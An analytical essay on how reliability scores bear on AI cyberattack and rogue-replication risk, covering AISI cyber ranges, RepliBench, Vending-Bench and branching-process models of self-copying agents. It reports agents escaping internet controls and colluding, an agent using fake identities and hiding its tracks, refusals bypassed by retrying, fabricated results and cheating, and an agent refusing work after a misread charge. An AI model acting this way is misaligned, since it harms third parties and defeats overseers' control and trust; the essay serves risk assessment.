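Checking improves reliability in a similar way to retrying. Suppose an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, a checker catches 80% of its mistakes and never rejects correct work, and the agent redoes rejected work until the checker accepts it. The agent's success rate per step rises to 97.8%. The formula is the same as for retries, with missed mistakes in place of failures that end the operation. The agent would complete ten steps 80% of the time, compared with 58% if the checker caught only half the mistakes.

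Both calculations depend on errors being independent. Suppose that on one step in 20 the agent always gives the same wrong answer, perhaps because it misunderstands a piece of software, and that it is right about 95% of the time on the others. It still averages 90%, but no number of votes can raise it above 95% per step, or about 60% over ten steps. A checker built on the same model may accept the same wrong answers.

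GPT-5's results on tasks of about two hours show how much shared errors could matter. If it has a 50% chance on each task in the third that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails, its single-attempt score is 50%. Retries with a reliable test could raise that to 67% at most, and a majority vote would leave it at 50%. Voting makes an agent's usual result on a task more likely, whether that result is right or wrong.

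Voting also needs a question small enough to answer several times and answers that a program can compare. METR deliberately builds tasks that are hard to split into independent pieces. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent could vote on what to try next, but more than one repair may be correct, and repeated attempts may agree on a wrong one.

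Giving agents more computing power or different software has had mixed results. GPT-5.5 was inconsistent on only one long task, and it succeeded consistently on that task once AISI removed the token limit. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt, but found only modest gains beyond 5 million. In preliminary tests, the same model seemed to do worse with two other sets of supporting software than with METR's usual one. With OpenAI's own Codex software, its 50% horizon fell below an hour.

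Steps that affect the outside world are the hardest to make reliable. An agent can draft a deceptive email nine times and vote on the best version, but voting can't establish whether the recipient will become suspicious, and the agent can't unsend the email. Code that runs on the agent's own computer is easy to test and retry. An attacker can therefore make the preparation for an attack much more reliable, but has less room to improve the steps it can test only on a live target.

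## What do multi-stage attacks show about success at every step?

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a better-protected network in all 12 attempts. Every step in both attacks has to succeed, so the results show how much a long chain of steps protects the target.

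### AISI's first two cyber ranges

The Last Ones, the best known of AISI's cyber ranges (simulated networks), imitates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The second range, Cooling Tower, is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). On both ranges, the agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

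AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first completions. A few weeks later, GPT-5.5 completed the same range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI then tested a newer checkpoint (a later version) of Mythos Preview and published a revised figure for GPT-5.5. The table gives all three scores for each result, using the standard estimates.

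| Model and range | Completed | Single-attempt score | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones (first report) | 2 of 10 | 20% | 53% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones (later report) | 3 of 10 | 30% | 71% | 0.8% |
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 30% | 71% | 0.8% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 60% | 97% | 17% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 30% | 71% | 0.8% |

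There are 120 ways to choose three of the newer Mythos Preview's ten attempts at The Last Ones. Four of these groups contain only failures, so pass@3 is 116/120, or 97%. Twenty contain only successes, so pass^3 is 20/120, or 17%.

Six completions in ten attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate from 26% to 88%, and so with a pass^3 from 2% to 68%. The improvement from three completions to six could also be chance. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur more than a third of the time. Cooling Tower, which the earlier checkpoint never completed, is better evidence that the newer one is stronger.

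### A completed run already contains every step

Of the three scores, only the 60% describes the danger to a single network. A completed run of The Last Ones requires success at all 32 steps, so this score already reflects the difficulty of succeeding at every step. If the steps were equally hard and independent, the agent would need to succeed at each one about 98.4% of the time to complete 60% of its runs, because 0.984^32 is about 0.6.

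The completion rate already reflects the difficulty of succeeding at every step, so applying pass^k to it counts that difficulty twice. Few assessors would raise 0.6 to the 32nd power because the attack has 32 steps, which would give a chance of about 1 in 13 million for something that happened in six tests out of ten. An easier mistake, with the same flaw, is to quote the pass^3 of 17% as the risk to one company. An agent would rarely take over the company's network three times in a row, but that doesn't protect the company, because the first takeover does the damage.

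Pass^3 is the right score if the attacker needs three takeovers and has one try at each. Someone who wants to shut down a service with two independent backups might be in that position. The score would then measure how hard it is to repeat the whole attack, which a single run can't show.

An assessor still has to multiply an agent's success rate on a range by the chance of passing each stage that the range leaves out. AISI's ranges begin after the intruder has entered the network, and they stop at a technical goal such as control of the network, before any theft or sabotage. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of getting in, the figure that Anterola and colleagues used for that phase, and a 60% chance of completing the attack from there. It then takes over the network in 36% of campaigns. If half of those takeovers led to serious harm, the overall chance would be 18%, the product of three factors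 that each cover a different part of the pathway.

Counting the steps in an attack is a poor substitute for testing the whole attack. At 98.4% per step, a 7-step chain should succeed 89% of the time, but the newer Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in only 3 of 10 attempts. A few hard steps can matter more than many easy ones, and the number of steps also depends on how the designers divide up the work. The earlier Mythos Preview got stuck in the parts of Cooling Tower that involve ordinary office computing, so its failure is little evidence of how well it handles industrial equipment.

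### Scores on separate steps overstate the whole

Scores on the parts of a chain do overstate an agent's chance of completing the whole chain. AISI's capture-the-flag exercises each test a particular skill by asking the agent to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert-level exercises but completed The Last Ones in 30%. On AISI's separate timed tasks, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest in every attempt, while even the newer checkpoint failed four of its ten attempts at the full attack.

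*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, reports a similar gap. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 single-skill challenges (91%) at least once, but averaged 59% on scenarios that cover an attack from start to finish. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because the first figure counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds, while the second is an average over attempts. The figures would therefore differ even if the tasks were equally hard. On a third set of 226 challenges that use real systems, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

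Average progress through a chain can also be mistaken for a success rate. In AISI's first test, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but it completed the whole attack in only three of ten runs (30%). The other seven runs must have stalled after about 18 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 completed half the steps on average and never finished the attack.

These averages allow a rough check on the assumption that every step is equally likely to succeed. Ten runs averaging 22 steps make 220 completed steps. Counting each of the seven unfinished runs as one failure, at the step where it stalled, gives a success rate of 220/227, or 96.9% per step. Raising that rate to the 32nd power predicts that 37% of runs would be completed, close to the 30% AISI observed. The same calculation for Opus 4.6 gives 94.1% per step and predicts one or two completions in ten runs. Opus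 4.6 had none, but a model with that success rate would have none in about a fifth of ten-run tests.

So these results are consistent with the assumption, though ten runs could hardly refute it. GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download, seems to fit it less well. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that we can't tell from such records whether a model lacked the skill for a particular step or couldn't keep a long operation going. The difference matters to a defender because a criminal could get past one hard step with help from a human expert or a second model, and the remaining steps might then be easy for the agent.

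An unfinished attack can still do harm. An intruder who stalls at step 18 of a network takeover may already have read confidential files. For a threat that needs only those files, the relevant figure is the share of runs that reach them, which can be much higher than the completion rate.

### A harder range with no failed runs

The gap between the three scores mostly disappears in the newest results. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a range with stronger security and no planted route to the goal, so the agents had to find weaknesses that the designers didn't know about. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An infrastructure problem cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

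Neither Astra model failed, so both score 100% on all three measures. Twelve successes in a row support a true success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence, and a pass^3 of at least 47%. At least under these test conditions, this rules out occasional luck as the only reason current agents complete long attacks, but it is far from proof of near-perfect reliability.

Pass@k and pass^k differ greatly only while a model succeeds some of the time. On The Last Ones, models spent months at that stage. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to no failures with GPT-6 Astra, so a safety case that relied on inconsistent performance would have had no warning period on that range. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and the models solved it the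 first time the institute used it.

Success also depends on how many tokens the evaluator lets the agent use. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at that point, about half of the 12 would have counted as failures. The same model's single-attempt score would have fallen from 100% to 50%, and its pass^3 from 100% to 9%. AISI has found that performance on its earlier ranges was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, so some of the failures there may be attacks that ran out of tokens.

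Several features of Zero Energy made it easier than a real network. A set-up error gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login details. AISI switched off one group of built-in Windows protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent security updates. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services. AISI also disabled the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks.

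Even so, AISI describes the results as a floor on what the models can do. Better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He added that the tests don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation.

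### When failure costs nothing

The ranges lack a defender who reacts, which is their most important omission. On The Last Ones, nobody is watching the network, and an agent isn't penalized for actions that would trigger an alert. It can fail at a step dozens of times and keep trying until it runs out of tokens. A completion rate of 60% therefore means that the agent gets through each step eventually, not that it gets each step right the first time.

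The result could hide large differences between agents. Suppose one agent succeeds in 80% of its tries at each step and another in 50%. On an undefended range with 32 steps and a large enough budget, both always finish, so a completion count alone can't tell them apart. If each failed try had a 10% chance of ending the operation, the retry formula given earlier shows that the first agent would finish 45% of the time and the second only 5%. An evaluator could distinguish them by counting the failed tries in each run, particularly those that a security team would probably have noticed.

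Zero Energy was a partly defended network. Its computers had automated protection, so some careless actions could have had consequences, but no security team investigated alerts or removed the intruder. Haigh said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable team.

Time would also matter if defenders were present. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6. If defenders had a 5% chance of detecting the intruder each hour, a 15.4-hour attack would stay hidden 45% of the time and a 42.6-hour attack only 11% of the time. Both models have perfect scores on the range, but the faster one would be about four times as likely to stay hidden. The Jakarta Post reports a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, probably its fastest run. An attack that quick would stay hidden about 77% of the time.

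A defended range would therefore give a better estimate of the risk to a well-run organisation. The existing results apply more directly to organisations that don't monitor their networks, where failures do little to set an attacker back. AISI has said it plans to add active monitoring and real-time incident response to future ranges.

Money is not much of an obstacle to repeated attacks. The median run on Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. On The Last Ones, a run that used all 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. With two downloadable models, it cost an estimated $46 (GLM-5.2) and $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro). At $85 per run, an agent that succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts would cost about $280 per success. The cheaper models were also much weaker on this range, so their cost per success isn't necessarily lower.

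Retrying after a refusal can be just as easy. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined one of AISI's separate cyber tasks, and AISI got past these refusals with a few repeat attempts. Inconsistent refusal lowers a model's pass^k, but it offers little protection if asking again takes almost no effort.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Real attacks have also depended more on the number of tries than on consistency. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used the company's Claude model in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

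If "a few" means three, the success rate was 10% per target. An attacker with a 10% chance against each of 30 independent targets has a 96% chance of at least one success, and a practically zero chance of succeeding against all of them. Those odds are good for a spy agency that wants useful secrets from any source. If it needed the secrets of one particular company, its chance would be closer to 10%, unless it could keep trying. The same campaign can therefore be a best-of-30 problem for the attacker even though it is a single-attempt problem for each target.

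Claude also made up findings during the campaign. An agent working alone can't retry after a failure it hasn't noticed, but human operators can check the claimed results and tell the agent to try again. Fabrication is therefore a more serious obstacle to autonomous attacks than to supervised ones.

Anthropic's account describes a campaign that the company found and stopped. A developer that notices misuse can close the attacker's accounts, which ends the attacks on every target at once, even those that were going well. A developer can't stop attackers this way if they run a downloadable model on their own computers. AISI estimates that the best downloadable models it tested were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cyber capability.

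### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack.

That 58% is a participation rate. It doesn't measure how often each agent succeeded, and the attack may not have needed a high success rate from any of them. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed* describes agents that collaborated through unauthorised channels and kept looking for other routes when they were blocked. If 700 agents each had an independent 1% chance of finding a way in, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 99.9%.

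Agents can gain even more from sharing what they find than from their numbers. Suppose 100 agents face a chain of ten steps, and each agent gets one try at each step with a 10% chance of success. If they work separately, the chance that any of them completes the chain is about 1 in 100 million. If one agent's success lets all the others move on to the next step, the group fails a step only when all 100 agents fail it, so it completes the chain more than 99.9% of the time. Each agent is still very unlikely to succeed at all ten steps itself, so pass^k measured on one agent at a time would not reveal this danger.

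More agents also make more mistakes. The 100 agents would fail about 900 times over the ten steps. If each failure had a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising an alarm that stopped them all, their chance of success would drop to about 41%. A large group of agents is therefore most dangerous where failures attract little attention.

These calculations are simplified, and the Hugging Face agents surely didn't have equal and independent chances of success. But the incident shows that one agent's attempt, the unit used by all the scores in this field, can be the wrong unit for an attack by many agents.

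### AISI's own incident

Later that month, AISI discovered that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, all with internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. If that rate applied independently to eight further runs, the chance of such behaviour would be about 1 in 270,000 for all eight and 85% for at least one. When a single bad action can do harm, consistency doesn't matter, and a developer who wants to know whether a model will ever act this way should look at the equivalent of pass@k.

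The 21% is a weak basis for a forecast, though. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts and materials it had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

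The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, but the operation continued. After someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Three days after the unsanctioned activity began, an alert flagged unusual data leaving AISI's systems, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

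The agent thus had time to try several approaches on several people and needed only one to work. Each approach required a real person to make a mistake, and in the most serious cases nobody made one. AISI notes that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

### A chain of laboratory work

In biology, by contrast, a failed step can waste days of work and scarce materials. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a sequence of biology tasks. Of those with help from AI models, 5.2% completed the full sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

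These percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few completions, the results are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the completion rate to almost a tripling. They don't show that AI help was useless, much less that it made people worse at the work.

The results for the separate tasks look more favourable to AI. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. A modest gain per task could still compound into a large one over a sequence. If AI made each of three successive steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would become 2.7 times as likely, but the interval would widen to between 0.4 and 18.

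Even if AI certainly helped people with the typical task, it might not help them complete the whole sequence, because it may not help with the hardest step. Only a comparison of complete attempts can settle this, and when just 6% of people finish, that comparison needs far more than 153 participants. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it can't measure how much current models would help.

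## Does sustained autonomous operation require unbroken success?

An AI that keeps itself running without human help can fail often, as long as it recovers from its mistakes or makes new copies faster than it loses old ones. The only failures it must avoid every time are those that would end the whole operation, such as losing an account that every copy depends on.

METR calls this threat rogue replication. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), METR defines it as an AI's ability to acquire and maintain the resources it needs to operate independently of humans, mainly money and computing power, and to evade shutdown. METR treats it as one of two likely precursors to an AI takeover, along with AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold.

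### METR's argument that replication needs reliability

METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models could become capable of rogue replication within six months. It extended the past growth in their time horizons and took a pessimistic case, which gave a 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It expected most other reasonable methods to give less than 20 hours, and judged that even 20 hours would fall short. It gave three main reasons:

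- **Failure rates.** METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so agents would still fail more than 20% of the time on tasks that take a person a day. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version of it failed all ten attempts at two software projects of more than 20 hours.
- **Messy conditions.** Agents do better on software benchmarks than in real settings. Earlier agents could solve hard coding tasks while making catastrophic errors in stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.
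- **Opponents.** A rogue AI would have to evade police and fraud-prevention teams. METR expected this to take "significant robustness and reliability" in operations much more complex than its test tasks.

METR did not say what success rate would be enough. The last two reasons would also apply to an agent with a much longer horizon, because a horizon measured on tidy tasks without opponents can't show how the agent would cope with either problem.

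Horizons have since reached the range METR was discussing. By May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, had passed the pessimistic figure for OpenAI's models. METR (2026) found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is beyond what METR's tasks can measure.

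METR later became more worried, but about a narrower threat. In February and March 2026, it assessed whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission inside the company that made them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents could plausibly start a small one, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

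These agents could complete some software projects that take experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent. METR's earlier objection about opponents therefore still held despite the longer horizons. Irregular found a similar gap in a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 100% on tests of network attacks and of finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

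The spring assessment may already be out of date. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, which ran from August to October 2026.

### Tests of the separate skills

AISI tests the skills that replication would require one at a time. AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) has 20 families of tasks, which cover four abilities:

- **Obtaining weights.** The agent copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to another server despite security measures.
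- **Obtaining resources.** It signs up for a cloud computing account, or fakes a selfie and matching identity card to pass a financial company's customer check.
- **Replicating onto new computers.** It installs a working copy of itself on other machines, and the copy then has to do the same.
- **Persistence.** It sets up a system for controlling a network of machines and keeps its access to them.

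The best of seven models tested had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9. Models handled cloud providers' websites and cryptocurrency payments well, but failed the identity check completely. They also did poorly at setting up lasting copies of themselves and getting past realistic protections on model weights. Some gave false reports of finishing a task when they had taken no action, which would be a serious weakness in an agent with nobody to check its work.

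Agents with very different abilities can have a pass@10 of 50%. If the tasks are equally hard, an agent needs a success rate of only 6.7% per attempt to reach that score, because 1 − 0.933^10 is about 0.5. An agent with that success rate at each of the four stages would complete the whole sequence about once in 50,000 tries with one attempt per stage, and about once in 16 with ten attempts per stage.

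An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks in each family also has a pass@10 of 50%, but if each stage presented it with a random task, it would complete the sequence in one of 16 attempts, without retrying any stage. The score also doesn't measure whether an agent could retry in practice. An agent can easily resubmit a failed sign-up form, but a failed attempt to steal weights may alert the developer.

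AISI says that a model which can't do all these tasks probably can't replicate, but success on every task would not show that it can. Some stages may also be unnecessary, since an open-weight model would not have to steal weights that anyone can download.

AISI's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* is better evidence about single attempts because it gives average success rates over ten attempts per task, not best-of-10 scores. It covers 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60%. They did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing copies and keeping access.

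That unevenness lowers the chance of completing the whole sequence. Four stages with a 60% success rate each give a 13% chance of completing all four, while two at 90% and two at 30% give 7%, despite having the same average. AISI also notes that its tasks are simplified and that a real attempt would have to stay undetected throughout. It found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

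At least one newer test seems to measure copying as a single operation. Wizwand's *Autonomous replication on target-1 (citrusdrop) API model runs*, an entry on a site that collects benchmark results, lists a "responding replica rate", apparently the share of runs that ended with a working copy. The rate was 6% for Claude Opus 4, 16% for Opus 4.5 and 81% for Opus 4.6, all released within nine months. GPT-5.4's rate was 33%. These rates seem to leave out refusals, and GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it produced a copy in about 15% of all runs. The figures are second-hand and cover one target, and they don't show whether a copy could pay for itself or avoid discovery. But the rise between Claude models is a reason not to rely on RepliBench scores from 2025.

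### What happens when an agent runs a business for months

A rogue AI would also have to stay solvent, and simulated businesses test that ability. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It researches products, orders stock by email, sets prices, and instructs a second agent to restock the machine and collect the cash. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

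The steps are simple, so the benchmark mainly tests whether an agent can keep doing them properly. Each model ran the task five times, and one person did it once for comparison. The table gives results for the person and four of the nine models. Net worth includes cash and unsold stock.

| Operator | Average final net worth | Lowest final net worth | Average days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
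| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made far more than the person, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. In its shortest run it sold nothing. It treated an order as delivered when it hadn't arrived, failed to restock the machine, and decided to close the business. When the $2 fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a financial crime and then refused to do any more work.

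Other models made much the same mistake but failed in different ways. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had already arrived. For about 1,300 messages, o3-mini typed out the names of its tools instead of using them. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened to take legal action against a supplier with one second's notice. Backlund and Petersson note that a person could have recovered by waiting and checking again.

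So these operations ended because the agents didn't recover from a mistake that cost very little. Sonnet still had $476 in its worst run, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days. In the retry formula given earlier, d (the chance that a failure ends the operation) depends partly on how the agent reacts. Even these models could recover. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure, but more than 800 messages later it noticed the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and started selling again.

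Backlund and Petersson found little sign that the agents broke down because their memory filled up. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its memory was full, and the correlation between the two dates across models was only 0.17. Giving GPT-4o mini more memory made its results worse.

The lowest score matters to someone relying on a single Sonnet agent, since two of the five runs made no money. The average is more relevant to a group of five agents that shares its funds, which would have turned $2,500 into about $11,000 despite those failures. But much of that $11,000 was unsold stock, which an AI can't use to pay for servers. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than $500 in cash.

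All these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones do much better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year, with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score depends only on the money a model has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, and Epoch AI says even the best models earn a small fraction of that.

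In a version where agents compete, Claude Opus 5 finished with a higher average balance ($11,182) than its rivals, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Competition affects prices and sales, so the result isn't comparable with scores for agents working alone.

An average balance also does not show how many runs collapsed. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a benchmark with several vending sites, argues more broadly that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. For rogue replication, the most useful additional figures would be the share of runs that stayed solvent all year and how often agents recovered after a mistake.

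### A population only has to replace its losses

Suppose each copy of a rogue AI has a 60% chance of setting up two successors before it stops working, and otherwise leaves none. The chance that ten copies in a row succeed is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, so an assessor who applied pass^k to the operation would call it almost hopeless.

Yet each copy leaves 1.2 successors on average, so the population tends to grow. Let E be the chance that the line started by one copy eventually dies out. That happens if the copy leaves no successors, or if it leaves two and both of their lines die out:

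E = 0.4 + 0.6E²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and the smaller one is the chance of dying out. A line started by one copy therefore survives indefinitely one time in three. If ten copies start separate lines, the chance that all ten lines die out is (2/3)^10, or 1.7%, so at least one survives about 98% of the time.

Statisticians call this a branching process and also use it to model the early spread of a disease. More generally, if each copy leaves two successors with probability p and none otherwise, the chance that the line dies out is (1 − p)/p for any p above 0.5. At 0.5 or below, the line always dies out eventually.

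| Chance that a copy leaves two successors (p) | Line from one copy survives | At least one of ten lines survives | Ten successes in a row (p^10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 0.55 | 18% | 87% | 0.3% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 98% | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 75% | over 99.99% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 95% | over 99.99% | 60% |

A population of copies can survive indefinitely only if each copy leaves more than one successor on average. If a copy succeeds with probability p, leaving two successors when it succeeds and none when it fails, the threshold is p = 0.5. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the chance of ten successes in a row only from about 0.1% to 0.6%, but it takes a group of ten copies from certain eventual extinction to almost certain survival. If each success leaves three successors, the threshold falls to one in three.

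Copies don't need to last long either. The intruder described earlier, with a 1% chance of discovery each day, would rarely last a year. But if a copy with the same daily risk also had a 2% chance each day of setting up another like itself, its line would have a 50% chance of surviving indefinitely. Most lines that die out do so early. In the example with p = 0.6, 60% of them end when the first copy fails, and 82% end within three generations. Early detection is therefore especially valuable.

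METR's argument for reliability still applies within each cycle of replication, because a copy has to get through several stages before it has a successor. If a cycle has four stages with a 60% chance each and no retries, it succeeds 13% of the time, and each successful copy would need to leave at least eight successors to keep the population from shrinking. With two successors per success, the agent needs about an 84% chance at each stage, since 0.84^4 is about 0.5. That is well above AISI's 2025 averages, which came from simplified tasks, but far below the near-perfect reliability that a long unbroken operation would need. Retries would lower the required chance further.

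Agents have already worked in ways that made individual failures unimportant. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes agents in the Hugging Face incident that "sacrificed" themselves for what they called the swarm. One hesitated, then apparently agreed to try an experiment that would make it fail its own test. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the incident for METR, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". But OpenAI provided the computers, so these agents never had to earn money or replace lost copies. The incident is evidence of cooperation, but it is little evidence about whether a population of agents could support itself.

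### What could stop a population of copies

The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, but copies of one model share its weaknesses. In Vending-Bench, even models from different companies made the same mistake about deliveries. Suppose nobody knows whether a new identity check will stop the AI, and there is a 50% chance that every copy has p = 0.9 and a 50% chance that every copy has p = 0.3. The average is still 0.6, but ten copies now establish a lasting population only half the time. Starting with 1,000 copies would make almost no difference, because every line still dies out when p = 0.3.

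A population of copies still needs unbroken success in avoiding events that would stop every copy at once, so pass^k applies to the population as a whole instead of to a single agent. For example, if a developer or cloud provider has a 10% chance of shutting down the whole population in each generation, the population has at most a 35% chance of lasting ten generations and a 12% chance of lasting twenty, however many copies it has.

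A developer can close the accounts of AI copies that use its paid service, as it can with human attackers, but no single action can shut down all the copies that hold their own weights on machines in several countries. Copies that work together can expose one another, however, so the risk grows with their number. If each copy has a 0.1% chance per generation of revealing the whole network, the chance of exposure per generation is about 6% with 60 copies and 63% with 1,000. Isolated copies avoid that danger, but can't share money or warn each other about defences.

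Defenders also have to find the copies before they can shut them down. After the Hugging Face incident, METR's three investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to search the agents' records. Mother Jones reports that they considered a manual analysis completely infeasible in the time available. They noticed no cases of the model lying, but weren't confident they would have caught it. The investigators at least had those records, and a population of copies on rented or stolen computers would be harder to trace.

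A growing population of copies can also run out of resources. The first copies might take the easiest money and the least protected servers, leaving later ones to compete for the rest. The simulated vending agents had this problem on a small scale when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and then undercut it. If scarcity reduced p from 0.6 to 0.45, each copy would leave 0.9 successors on average and the population would shrink. Even so, a population of 1,000 would have about 350 copies left after ten generations, and each could do harm while it was running.

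## How should a risk assessment use these scores?

A risk assessment should use the score that matches what it counts as one attack. If it counts attacks per year, it should use the probability that one whole attack succeeds. A best-of-k score would then count retries twice, and an all-of-k score would require repeated successes that most attackers don't need.

### From benchmark tasks to step probabilities

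Benchmarks don't measure how often real attacks succeed, so Murray and colleagues ask experts to relate benchmark results to attack success. For each step in an attack, the experts see about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. They suppose that a criminal group has full access to a model and that one of these tasks is the hardest the model can solve, then estimate the group's chance of completing the step. The analysts draw a curve through the answers so they can read off a step probability for a later model without interviewing the experts again.

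The "hardest" task a model can solve here means one it solves more than 9 times in 10, while doing at least as well on easier tasks and mostly failing at harder ones. Murray and colleagues also put the question to language models playing the part of security experts, using a prompt that refers to the hardest task a model can solve "consistently". This is still a single-attempt score with a 90% threshold, so a model that only just meets it has a pass^8 of 43%.

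An analyst who uses a different score to place a model on this scale will get the wrong step probability. A model that solves a task 30% of the time has a pass@10 of 97%, so an analyst using best-of-ten results could count the task as solved even though the model usually fails it. The experts made their estimate for that task assuming a model three times as reliable, so the step probability will be too high.

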